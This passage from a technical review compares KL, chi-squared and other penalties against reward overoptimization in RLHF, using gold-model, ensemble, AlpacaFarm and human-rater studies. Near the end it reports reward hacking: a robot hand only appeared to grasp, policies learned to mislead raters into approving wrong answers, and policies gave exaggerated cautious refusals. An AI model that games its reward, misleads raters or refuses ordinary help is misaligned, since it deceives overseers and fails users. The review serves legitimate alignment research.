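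The KL runs also may not have penalized reverse KL. For each sampled response, Laidlaw and colleagues added λ(log u + 1/u − 1) to the training loss, where u is again the ratio of the new probability to the original one and λ is the coefficient. Averaged over the policy's own responses, this term equals λ times reverse KL, but its gradient averages to that of forward KL. For one response the gradient is λ(1 − 1/u)∇log π. The part with the 1 averages to zero, and the rest averages to the gradient of λ · KL(π_ref || π), the forward KL penalty, which does little to hold back an overrated response. The matching chi-squared term, λ(u + 1/u − 2), still holds such responses back strongly because its gradient includes half the true chi-squared gradient. If the software differentiated both terms as written, the experiment compared chi-squared with something weaker than the usual KL penalty, which developers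 subtract from the reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the penalties outside language, in simulators of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing and in a small grid world. A policy in these environments takes many actions in sequence, so an experimenter can penalize changes in its choices or in its *occupancy measure*, which is how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. With the penalty on occupancy, chi-squared beat KL in all four environments, by 9.17 to 6.86 in the grid world and by smaller amounts elsewhere. With the penalty on choices alone, KL was slightly ahead in three of the four. Penalizing choices and penalizing occupancy are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, so neither set of results is obviously the better guide to language models.

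### Ensembles, with and without a KL penalty

Coste and colleagues changed the reward instead of the distance penalty. They used five proxies that differed only in their random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. *Mean optimization* averages the five scores. *Worst-case optimization* takes the lowest. *Uncertainty-weighted optimization* takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance.

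Suppose four proxies score a response at 2 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 7. The average is 3, so exploiting the mistake still raises the policy's reward. The worst-case score is the lowest of the five, which is 2. The variance is 4, so with a multiplier of 0.5 the uncertainty-weighted score is 1. If all five proxies make the same mistake, every method returns 7 and the ensemble gives no protection. Shared mistakes are a concern here because the five proxies start from the same pretrained model and differ only in the order of their training data and the starting values of the layer that outputs the score.

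The main experiments used the 7B judge, the 1.4B policy and 44M proxies. In best-of-n, all three combinations finished with gold rewards up to about 30% higher than the average for single proxies. With 25% of the labels flipped, the advantage grew to about 75%. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization showed no overoptimization in either condition, but mean optimization did when the labels were noisy.

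Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative combinations reduced it but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2 to remove overoptimization, which substantially lowered its final gold reward. At every KL coefficient that Coste and colleagues tried with noisy labels, the conservative combinations matched or beat the average single proxy.

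Coste and colleagues used three seeds for the main PPO runs and chose the KL coefficient for each method by final gold reward. Because the KL baseline was tuned, this is better evidence than a margin at one coefficient. Most of the other PPO curves used one seed per method, although the single-proxy results average over five different proxies. The ensembles kept their advantage with 1.3B proxies, which are nearly the size of the policy. But the ensembles were compared only with KL, so the results don't show whether an ensemble would add anything to a tuned chi-squared penalty.

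The result also suggests that a KL penalty can do more than act as early stopping. The two may be equivalent with a single proxy, but with an ensemble, combining a small penalty with a conservative reward limited overoptimization with less loss of performance than using either alone.

### Comparisons with language models as judges

Several frequently cited comparisons use a large language model instead of a gold reward model to judge which of two responses is better. The proxy in these studies was not trained on the judge's labels, so a policy can lose to a rival either because of overoptimization or because the judge's preferences differ from those the proxy was trained on. These studies are useful evidence about regularizers, but they don't replicate a gold-model result.

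Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) compared the most kinds of penalty in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*. They trained LLaMA 7B with PPO using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here with about 0.2% as many parameters. A pool of OpenAI models judged the policies' answers to 805 instructions against those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. After 100 steps, the average win rate over three runs was 49.8% with a Jensen-Shannon penalty, 48.2% with no penalty, and 46.7% with the standard KL penalty, up from 37.0% at the start.

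Two features of the design make this ranking less reliable. Sun and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.02 throughout, which made Jensen-Shannon a much milder penalty than KL. Jensen-Shannon also beat no penalty, though, so its success isn't only due to mildness. Removing the KL penalty helped, which suggests that 100 steps of LoRA training were too few for serious overoptimization, or that a KL coefficient of 0.02 was too strong. Sun and colleagues suspect that LoRA acts as a regularizer by leaving most weights unchanged, but they lacked the hardware to check by training the whole model.

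The ranking changes when the policies are judged on factual accuracy. Sun and colleagues had them write short biographies and measured the fraction of individual claims that were correct. The KL policy scored 39.4%, the policy with no penalty 38.4%, and the Jensen-Shannon policy, which did best on preference, 38.2%. These differences are small. The Jensen-Shannon policy also wrote longer biographies, averaging 199 tokens against 171 with KL.

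The most instructive result in this study is that two estimators of the same KL penalty performed differently. The standard estimator penalizes each sampled token by log u, while an alternative that Sun and colleagues label "Bregman" penalizes it by 1/u − 1 + log u. Both average to the same reverse KL, yet the alternative reached 49.0%, 2.3 points higher, probably because the two give the policy different incentives. Suppose training has cut a token's probability to a tenth of its original value, so u = 0.1. The standard penalty is then −2.3, a bonus that encourages the policy to restore the token. The alternative penalty is 6.7, which discourages the token further. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that KL grew faster with the alternative. An experiment that reports only "a KL penalty" therefore hasn't fully specified its baseline.

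Huang and colleagues tested chi-squared preference optimization, a version of DPO that uses their mixture of chi-squared and KL divergence as the regularizer. They trained a 1B policy with three seeds to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a fixed baseline, with standard errors.

| β | Passes over the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
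|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the best setting for each, DPO and the chi-squared method differ by 0.7 points, well within the error. At the worst, DPO loses almost every comparison, while the chi-squared method still wins half. Part of that contrast comes from the parametrization, because at equal β the chi-squared method adds its own penalty to DPO's full KL penalty and is therefore always stricter. Huang and colleagues measured a much lower KL for it than for DPO at the same β. *GAW-PO* also found that DPO deteriorates in a range of β that includes 0.005.

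Still, a developer who sets β ten times too low would do much better with the chi-squared method. In this experiment the method tolerated a penalty that was too weak, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues found tolerance for one that was too strong. The experiments differ too much for their results to contradict each other, but they show different kinds of robustness.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, covered a wider range of settings, with three offline methods, seven values of β and policies of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. The task was again TL;DR, with GPT-4 as the judge. For all three methods, win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. Runs with weak penalties often peaked after a quarter of a pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning law fitted the win rates with half the error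 of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL fitted about as well as the law.

The methods differ in how they treat a pair that the policy already orders correctly. Let x be the margin by which the policy favours the preferred response, measured as β times the difference in log-ratios. DPO's loss, −log σ(x), keeps falling as x grows, so training keeps widening the margin. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses (x − 1)², which shrinks the margin once it passes 1. SLiC, a hinge-loss method, uses max(0, 1 − x), which stops widening the margin at 1 but doesn't shrink it. Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO drifted less at the same β and was less prone to overoptimization, while SLiC behaved much like DPO, so it doesn't seem to be enough for a loss to stop widening the margin.

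They also tested a penalty on long answers, since length is often exploited to raise reward. The penalty changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse. This is a reason not to treat every reward failure as a preference for length.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, suggest why offline methods drift so easily. Near the reference policy, part of the DPO or IPO loss behaves like a squared penalty on the difference in log-ratios. If the responses come from the current policy, the gradient of this penalty matches that of reverse KL. Offline, the responses come from the reference policy, and the gradients stop matching as the current policy moves away from it. The loss can then lower the probability of both responses in a pair and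 shift that probability to unlabelled responses.

Their remedy is to multiply the loss for each pair by the product of the two probability ratios, π/π_ref, so that old responses can replace fresh ones. This product can be very large for long responses, so they cap it, which stabilizes training but makes the correction inexact. The method also can't account for responses that are missing from the data. Nguyen and colleagues report that it outperformed both the uncorrected methods and other remedies, most clearly when regularization was weak. This fits Huang and colleagues' results, where the choice of method also mattered most at low β.

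### When the penalties should differ

An example with three possible responses shows why chi-squared's advantage might be large, small or absent. The reference policy gives an ordinary response 90% of the time, a good one 9.9% of the time and a terrible one 0.1% of the time. Their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −5. The proxy scores them 0, 1 and *h*, so it is right about the first two and overrates the third. Before training, the average gold reward is 0.094.

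Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Under chi-squared, using Wu and colleagues' definition, it multiplies each probability by 1 + (r − c)/(2β), where c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and sets any negative result to zero. For each h, the middle columns of the table give the highest gold reward each penalty can reach when an experimenter tunes β with full knowledge of the gold rewards. The last two columns fix β at 0.29 for KL and 0.05 for chi-squared, which are close to the best values for h = 1.5.

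| Proxy score h of the terrible response | KL, tuned | Chi-squared, tuned | KL, β = 0.29 | Chi-squared, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.88 | −0.37 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.45 | −5.00 | 0.41 |

At h = 1, the proxy gives the good and terrible responses the same score, and no penalty distinguishes them either. Both optimal policies give the ordinary response zero probability and keep the other two in their original ratio of 99 to 1, though the KL policy only approaches this result as β shrinks to zero.

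At h = 1.5, KL's exponential weighting starts to matter. The best KL policy makes the good response 7.5 times as likely as under the reference policy and the terrible one 42 times as likely, so the terrible response appears 4% of the time. With chi-squared, those multiples are about 10 and 15, and the terrible response appears 1.5% of the time. At h = 10, the best KL policy needs a β of about 16, which keeps it very close to the reference policy, and its gold reward of 0.095 is barely an improvement.

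At h = 1.5, the chi-squared policy is better than the best KL-regularized policy even though it moves further from the reference, with a KL of 2.3 against 1.3. If the KL-regularized policy also moves to a KL of 2.3, its proxy reward is slightly higher than the chi-squared policy's, at 1.03 against 1.01, because KL regularization maximizes proxy reward at a given KL. But its gold reward is 0.20, against 0.91 for the chi-squared policy, because the extra 2% of proxy reward comes almost entirely from the terrible response.

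A developer doesn't know h, so a regularizer's tolerance of a poorly chosen β may matter more than its best score. As h rises from 1.5 to 10, the best β for KL rises more than fiftyfold, while the best β for chi-squared stays close to 0.05. In the fixed columns, one chi-squared coefficient therefore works tolerably in every row, but a KL coefficient chosen for h = 1.5 is disastrous at h = 10. Making both penalties ten times too weak at h = 1.5 lowers the gold reward to 0.64 with chi-squared and to nearly −5 with KL. Huang and colleagues saw something similar at their lower β.

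Chi-squared's advantage over KL depends on the terrible response being rare. Suppose the terrible response starts at 1% and the good response at 9%, with h = 1.5. The reference policy then has a gold reward of 0.04, and tuned policies reach only 0.04 with the KL penalty and 0.14 with chi-squared. If both responses start at 5%, any movement toward higher proxy reward lowers gold reward, so the best policy under either penalty is the reference policy.

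Huang and colleagues use a four-response example to show how such errors can arise from ordinary data. Two responses are so rare that a dataset of n comparisons may contain neither. One is excellent and the other worthless, but without data on either, the fitted reward may rank the worthless one higher. The chi-squared method limits how far this error can move the policy. With β proportional to 1/√n, its loss relative to a safe, common response shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. DPO either moves too far toward the worthless response or, with a larger β, stays too close to the reference policy, and tuning β does not close the gap. The example proves that KL can fail badly where chi-squared does not, but it assumes the ranking error and doesn't measure how often real reward models make one.

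### Heavy-tailed reward error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied the extreme form of this problem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If reward error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than exponentially, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily little KL and no improvement in true reward. If the error has a light tail and is independent of true quality, loosening the KL penalty raises true reward.

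A power law shows how this is possible. Suppose the chance that the proxy overrates a reference response by more than M is 1/M³. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one in a billion reference responses. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time gains at least 10 in proxy reward, with a KL of only about 0.15. Errors above a million occur in one in 10¹⁸ reference responses, and producing those 0.01% of the time instead raises the gain to at least 100 and lowers the KL to about 0.003. With an exponential tail, where the chance of an error above M is e^(−M), the gain of 10 from errors above 1,000 would need a KL of about 10.

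Chi-squared is much harder to evade. In the power-law example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 for the first policy and 10 billion for the second. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a general guarantee of this kind. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and gold reward on the reference policy's responses, and measure both gains in standard deviations over those responses. Then

gold gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)),

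where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. The argument splits the proxy into a part proportional to gold reward and an uncorrelated remainder. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), and a policy can't raise the average of any quantity by more than √χ² of its standard deviations.

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 2.5 and a χ² of 9, the gold gain is at least 0.88. If χ² is 25 for the same proxy gain, the bound is negative and does not rule out a loss in gold reward. The bound's only assumption about the tails of the rewards is that their variance is finite, so it covers many heavy-tailed errors for which KL gives no protection.

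Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of open reward models' scores and found them consistent with light-tailed error. This makes the catastrophic case look unlikely for current learned rewards, though they warn that future sources of reward could behave differently. But light tails don't settle the choice between KL and chi-squared. In the three-response example, every reward is bounded, so the tails are as light as possible, and KL still reaches only 0.53 while chi-squared reaches 0.91.

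The important factors there are how far a proxy overrates rare responses that training can still reach, and whether those responses are worse than common ones. Gao and colleagues' curves show that such errors exist, since independent, normally distributed noise could not make gold reward fall. The size of the errors is harder to infer, because the modest margin between the tuned penalties in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment could come from mild overrating or from a mixture of severe errors on rare responses and errors on common ones that neither penalty can fix.

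### Which rankings agree

Only two rankings in the table below have support from more than one of these studies, and both concern chi-squared. "Gold" marks a result from a gold reward model.

| Ranking | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared slightly ahead of KL, each at its best setting | Laidlaw and colleagues: 16.94 against 16.81 (gold); Huang and colleagues: 56.5% against 55.8% (GPT-4o) | Same direction in both, with both margins inside the noise |
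| Chi-squared works over a wider range of coefficients | Laidlaw and colleagues: five of nine against two of nine (gold); Huang and colleagues: 50.6% against 14.7% at β = 0.005 (GPT-4o) | Both, but for opposite mistakes in the coefficient |
| Some penalty ahead of none at the end of a run | Laidlaw and colleagues: 16.81 with KL against 9.16 (gold); Sun and colleagues: 46.7% with KL against 48.2% (language models) | Conflict, perhaps because of short LoRA runs |
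| KL penalty no better than stopping early | Gao and colleagues (gold) | One study, one pair of model sizes |
| Conservative ensemble with a small KL penalty ahead of a single proxy with KL | Coste and colleagues (gold) | One study, with clean and noisy labels |
| Jensen-Shannon ahead of KL | Sun and colleagues: 49.8% against 46.7% (language models) | One study, one coefficient |
| IPO less prone to overoptimization than DPO or SLiC | Rafailov and colleagues (GPT-4) | One study, three policy sizes |
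| Importance-weighted offline training ahead of the uncorrected version | Nguyen and colleagues | One study, clearest with weak regularization |

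## Replacing the simulated judge with human raters

The two experiments that favoured chi-squared over KL used reward models and language models as judges. Whether people would rank the penalties in the same order depends on how closely these judges match human raters. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested a simulated judge by training the same methods twice, once on simulated labels and once on human ones. The methods ranked in almost the same order both times. But the test did not compare penalties, and the best KL coefficient differed tenfold between the two kinds of label.

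### A simulator built from prompted language models

AlpacaFarm uses 13 simulated annotators in place of one gold reward model. Five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. Each annotator reads an instruction and two responses in random order, then picks one response. The annotators' prompts differ in format and in the number of worked examples. One GPT-4 annotator is also told to prefer long responses, and another to prefer short ones. When the simulator produces training labels, it flips each choice with 25% probability to imitate people who contradict themselves. It doesn't flip choices when it evaluates finished policies, because uniform noise would not change how the policies rank.

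The policy was LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 example responses. It wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions, and the simulator and a group of crowdworkers labelled the pairs separately. Dubois and colleagues chose 16 of 34 crowdworkers for their agreement with the researchers' own choices, and paid about $3,000 for the labels. They tuned each method on the simulated labels, then retrained some of the methods on the human labels, searching the hyperparameter ranges that had worked in simulation. Simulated annotators judged the policies trained on simulated labels, and people judged those trained on human labels. Both compared the policies' answers to 805 instructions with Davinci003's.

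The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors of up to 1.8 points. *Expert iteration* fine-tunes the policy on its own best-of-n responses, and *binary FeedME* fine-tunes it on the preferred response from each labelled pair. Dubois and colleagues did not train the four systems marked with an asterisk, so for those systems, only the judge differs between the columns.

| System | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
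|---|---|---|
| GPT-4* | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT* | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Supervised, 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples (the starting policy) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Davinci001* | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B, no fine-tuning* | 11.3 | 6.5 |

### What the rank correlation covers

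The Spearman correlation between the two columns is 0.98 (1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one reverses the other). It is 0.94 for the six systems that Dubois and colleagues trained, whose two rankings differ by a single swap of neighbours. Adding the other four systems brings in one more swap. The correlation for all ten is higher partly because they include GPT-4 and the raw LLaMA model, which almost any judge would put at opposite ends of the ranking.

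The human and simulated rankings of the trained systems differ in the order of the two supervised models. People preferred the one trained on 10,000 examples, by 44.3% to 40.7%, while the simulator rated the one trained on 52,000 higher, by 39.2% to 36.7%. Dubois and colleagues do not regard the simulator's ranking as a major mistake, since they would not expect the extra data to make a model much worse.

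In the other, larger swap, the simulator put ChatGPT nearly 15 points ahead of PPO, while people put it 2 points behind. Dubois and colleagues suspect that length explains the surprising human result. They had asked ChatGPT for short answers, which averaged 333 characters, whereas the human-trained PPO policy wrote 683 characters after 40 steps. But people chose the longer response 62% of the time and the simulator 64%, so length alone can't explain why they disagreed. Another possible cause is that simulated annotators favour text from the model they run on, which is ChatGPT for four of the 13.

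Four of the systems in the table learn from preferences: PPO, best-of-1024, expert iteration and FeedME. Human raters and the simulator rank these four in the same order. This agreement is encouraging, but a random ordering of four systems would match by chance one time in 24.

More importantly for the choice of penalty, no two systems in the table differ only in their regularizer. PPO had a KL penalty, and the other three had no explicit divergence penalty. A fifth method, Quark, combined a KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, but it did badly in simulation, so Dubois and colleagues never had people rate it. AlpacaFarm therefore supports the claim that a simulator can distinguish PPO from expert iteration, but it provides no direct evidence about how KL and chi-squared penalties compare.

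The margins also differ in size. PPO led expert iteration by 4.9 points in simulation and 9.4 points with human raters. With each penalty at its best setting, chi-squared led KL by only about one point with language models as judges. A simulator that correctly ranks two methods nine points apart could still reverse the order of two methods one point apart.

The KL coefficient did not transfer. Dubois and colleagues settled on 0.02 for PPO with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. They attribute the difference partly to the scale of the proxy's scores and note that the right value also depends on when training stops. In their runs PPO peaked after 40 to 80 steps out of 390, so stopping early also helped keep the policy close to its starting point.

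A developer who copied the simulated coefficient into human-data training would set the penalty ten times too weak. Huang and colleagues' chi-squared method still worked with an error of that size, unlike DPO. In Laidlaw and colleagues' sweep, however, both penalties failed when they were too weak. The most useful thing to learn about a penalty from a simulator may therefore be how well it tolerates a wrong coefficient, though nobody in these studies checked this with human labels.

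AlpacaFarm's design would suit a check with human raters, because PPO with a chi-squared penalty could be added to the methods it compares. Having people rate one policy on the 805 instructions cost $242. At that price, rating all 90 policies from Laidlaw and colleagues' sweep would cost about $22,000.

### Why a consistent judge hid overoptimization

The AlpacaFarm result that matters most for gold-model experiments comes from a simpler simulator that Dubois and colleagues also tested, a single GPT-4 prompt that always gave the same answer to the same question. By the usual test of agreement with human annotators, this judge was as good as the pool of 13. Both agreed with the majority of three annotators about 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth human.

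The noisy pool and the single GPT-4 judge gave different results when their labels were used for training. With labels from humans or the noisy pool, win rates rose as the policy's proxy reward increased and then fell. With labels from the single GPT-4 judge, they never fell. Best-of-1024 also came out far ahead of PPO under the GPT-4 judge, whereas with human labels and human judges PPO had the higher win rate, 55.1% to 50.7%. An experimenter who relied on the GPT-4 judge would have wrongly concluded that more optimization was harmless and that best-of-1024 was the better method.

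With human labels, the best of 16 responses won 51% of comparisons, about the same as the best of 1,024, so raters saw no benefit from the extra drift.

Dubois and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how much annotators vary. They took the majority of three annotations and measured how often another annotation disagreed with it.

| Annotator | Disagreement with the majority of three |
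|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| Pool of 13, no flipped labels | 0.26 |
| Human crowdworkers | 0.35 |
| Pool of 13, 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 |

They then separated the effects of random label flips and mixed annotators by training reward models on each kind of label and running best-of-n. Adding random flips to the single GPT-4 judge's labels was enough to cause overoptimization, although the effect was strongest when flips were combined with the full pool of annotators. The pool without flips caused none, so random noise mattered more than the mixture of annotators.

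Flipped labels have this effect because they give the proxy less information. If a judge would choose response A with probability p, flipping a quarter of the labels changes that probability to 0.25 + 0.5p. The new probability is closer to one half but on the same side of it, so with unlimited data the proxy would still learn which response is better. However, under the Bradley-Terry model, flipping a fraction ε of labels cuts the statistical information in each comparison to at most (1 − 2ε)² of its original value. For ε = 0.25 that is one quarter, so 10,000 labels with a quarter flipped carry no more information than 2,500 clean ones. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on less data overoptimize more, so noisy labels should have a similar effect.

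Gold-model experiments usually label the higher-scoring response as preferred every time, so their judge is even more consistent than the single GPT-4 prompt. For a given number of comparisons, they should therefore produce less overoptimization than human labels would. This prediction fits the results of Coste and colleagues, who had difficulty finding overoptimization under best-of-n without added noise. Gao and colleagues found clear overoptimization using labels without noise, but with smaller proxies and far more samples. This prediction is also a reason to prefer experiments that add noise, as Aouad and colleagues did in a check.

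Label noise could also change which regularizer works best. It did not in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, where flipping labels more than doubled the ensembles' existing advantage. None of the experiments described so far tested chi-squared regularization with flipped labels.

Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% in AlpacaFarm, and chose 25% because it was the lowest at which overoptimization appeared. The simulator's agreement with human data on overoptimization is therefore partly a result of that choice. The 25% rate also makes the simulated labels more variable than human labels (0.43 versus 0.35). A simple calculation that treats all pairs as equally hard reproduces the 0.43 and implies that a flip rate of about 12% would have matched human variability. The simulator showed no overoptimization even at 17.5%.

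If that calculation is roughly right, human labels cause more overoptimization than random noise of the same size. A plausible reason is that raters share habits, such as choosing the longer response or the one that contains a list, and collecting more data doesn't average out the resulting errors as it would random ones.

The noise in human labels varies with the responses being compared. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) measured how often two labelers agreed on which of two summaries was better. They agreed 69% to 71% of the time when the summaries came from supervised models, but only 60% of the time, with a standard error of 6 points, when both came from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Good responses are harder to tell apart, so labels probably get noisier as a policy improves, which a simulator with a fixed flip rate doesn't reproduce.

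### When people rate policies trained in the simulator

Dubois and colleagues also asked people to rate policies that had learned from simulated labels, without retraining them on human ones.

| Policy | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| PPO, human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16, human labels | 51% |
| PPO, labels from the single GPT-4 judge | 50% |
| Starting policy | 44% |
| PPO, labels from the noisy pool | 43% |

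The simulated judges had rated PPO about ten points above the starting policy, at 46.8% compared with 36.7%. Human raters saw no gain in the best PPO policy trained on the pool's labels. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing which method to use with human labels, but unreliable for measuring whether a particular policy had improved.

Using the single GPT-4 judge masked overoptimization, but its cleaner labels produced a policy that people liked better, by seven points. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a simulator's faithfulness and the quality of the policies it trains. So a judge that produces good policies isn't necessarily suitable for experiments on regularizers.

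The validation was narrow. Dubois and colleagues trained every policy from LLaMA 7B, used fairly simple instructions with no follow-up, and collected ratings from a small group of crowdworkers. Like gold-model experiments, the simulator also needs a judge much stronger than the policy.

### The proxy-judge gap and the judge-intent gap

Optimizing a learned reward can fail because the proxy mispredicts what the judge would choose (the *proxy-judge gap*) or because the judge chooses something other than what people want (the *judge-intent gap*). The gold-model testbed measures only the first. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand, trained on feedback from human raters, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The result would have been the same even if the proxy had predicted those raters perfectly.

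In a gold-model experiment, the judge's scores can differ from what was intended because the gold model can mispredict raters' judgments and because raters can be wrong about what is good. Replacing the gold model with human raters removes only the first source of error.

Leaving out this gap makes the testbed overstate how far a policy can safely drift. Suppose gold reward follows Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning law with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the illustrative values used earlier. Gold reward then peaks at a KL of about 20. Suppose also that the gold model overrates the policy by 0.1·d·log d, an error that grows as the policy drifts. The value to people then follows the same law with b = 0.5, and it peaks at 1.36 when KL is about 7.4. A developer who stopped at the gold peak would get a value of 1.12. The penalty that looked best in the testbed would be too weak, even though the testbed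 had measured gold reward without error.

This need not change which *type* of penalty is best, which depends on how rare the overrated responses were before training.

### Gold and proxy models of shared origin

An experiment can't detect mistakes that the proxy and gold models share. If both overrate long answers, a policy that learns to pad its answers gains gold reward as well as proxy reward, and the experiment records an improvement. Gao and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer to real settings because reward models correlate substantially with one another. In their experiments, the gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels, including its mistakes.

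Stiennon and colleagues give a sense of how large the overlap can be. They trained reward models of 1.3B and 6.7B parameters on the same human comparisons of summaries, starting from models of the same family. On pairs of summaries from a supervised model, the smaller reward model agreed with labelers 65.8% of the time and the larger one 70.8%. The two reward models agreed with each other more often, 78.8% of the time.

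Some of that agreement is legitimate, because two models that correctly predict the consensus will agree with each other even when an individual labeler departs from it. A rough calculation allows for this. Two labelers agreed on 68.6% of these pairs, as expected if each matched a common standard about 80% of the time. The two reward models would then match the standard about 76% and 84% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 68% of pairs, 11 points below their actual agreement. The calculation treats all pairs as equally hard, which real pairs aren't, but it suggests that the models shared many mistakes.

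This affects comparisons of regularizers because a penalty gets credit in the testbed only for preventing mistakes that the gold model detects. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, for example, a KL run collapsed but kept a respectable gold reward. Auditing with a second judge, as Raychev and colleagues did, can catch such cases if that judge doesn't share the gold model's weaknesses.

### Human ratings as drift increases

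Overoptimization of learned rewards appeared in human ratings before the gold-model testbed existed. Stiennon and colleagues trained a 1.3B policy to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO with several strengths of KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the results with summaries the posters had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers preferred the policy's summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually they liked the higher-scoring summaries less.

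The most heavily optimized policy had a KL of about 250. Instead of a sentence from a 28-year-old man who wants to learn gymnastics, it wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and continued in the same style. Stiennon and colleagues had aimed for summaries of at most 48 tokens, and over 48 tokens a KL of 250 makes a typical token about 180 times as likely as it was under the starting policy. Their final policies, which used a KL coefficient of 0.05, had KL values of 14 and 18.

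Their labelers' ratings also supported a later finding from the testbed that, at the same average proxy reward, PPO and best-of-n produce summaries of similar quality, even though PPO drifts further from the starting policy. The human experiment varied only the strength of one penalty, so it confirms the shape of the curve but does not show how different regularizers compare.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for overoptimization in models of up to 52B parameters at Anthropic. Collecting new human ratings throughout training is slow and expensive, so they split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They optimized policies against the "train" model and scored them with the "test" model. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later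 the test model's scores were lower. Larger reward models were more robust, as in the gold-model experiments.

A split like this needs no gold model, and a laboratory can apply it to its largest reward model. It detects mistakes that depend on which half of the data a model was trained on. Bai and colleagues point out that the test is inconclusive because the two models can fail in the same way. They compare two responses to a question about how US presidential elections work, one that admits to not knowing and one that gives a fluent explanation with subtle errors. Their reward models scored the fluent one much higher, and both models in a split might well make the same mistake.

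Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a policy from different points in training. The crowdworkers saw less improvement than the reward model had predicted, but much of the gap arose because the two were tested on different conversations. The reward model's predictions were based on single responses at the end of conversations that other models had written, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies under test. When the researchers used the reward model to score the crowdworkers' conversations, a significant part of the gap disappeared. An experimenter who compares proxy scores on one set of prompts with human ratings on another could easily mistake the effect of the different prompts for overoptimization.

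A clearer case arose earlier in the same project, when many policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, for instance recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. When labelling harmlessness, crowdworkers had picked the *more harmful* of two responses, so the reward model learned what to avoid but little about what an excellent answer would look like. Training on more helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

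Changing the KL penalty would probably have had less effect. Its coefficient in these experiments was only 0.001, and Bai and colleagues say the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". KL typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 units of reward. With a reward difference of 0.1, a judge would prefer the higher-scoring response about 52.5% of the time.

### When raters approve of worse answers

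Human ratings can also be a poor measure of quality after training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers to measure human approval and correctness separately. In one task, a 7B policy read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7B policy wrote programs. The researchers trained both policies with PPO, then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the output without knowing whether it came from before or after training.

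Approval rose in every setting, but correctness barely changed. The last two columns give percentages before and after training. For the last column, Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, points | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
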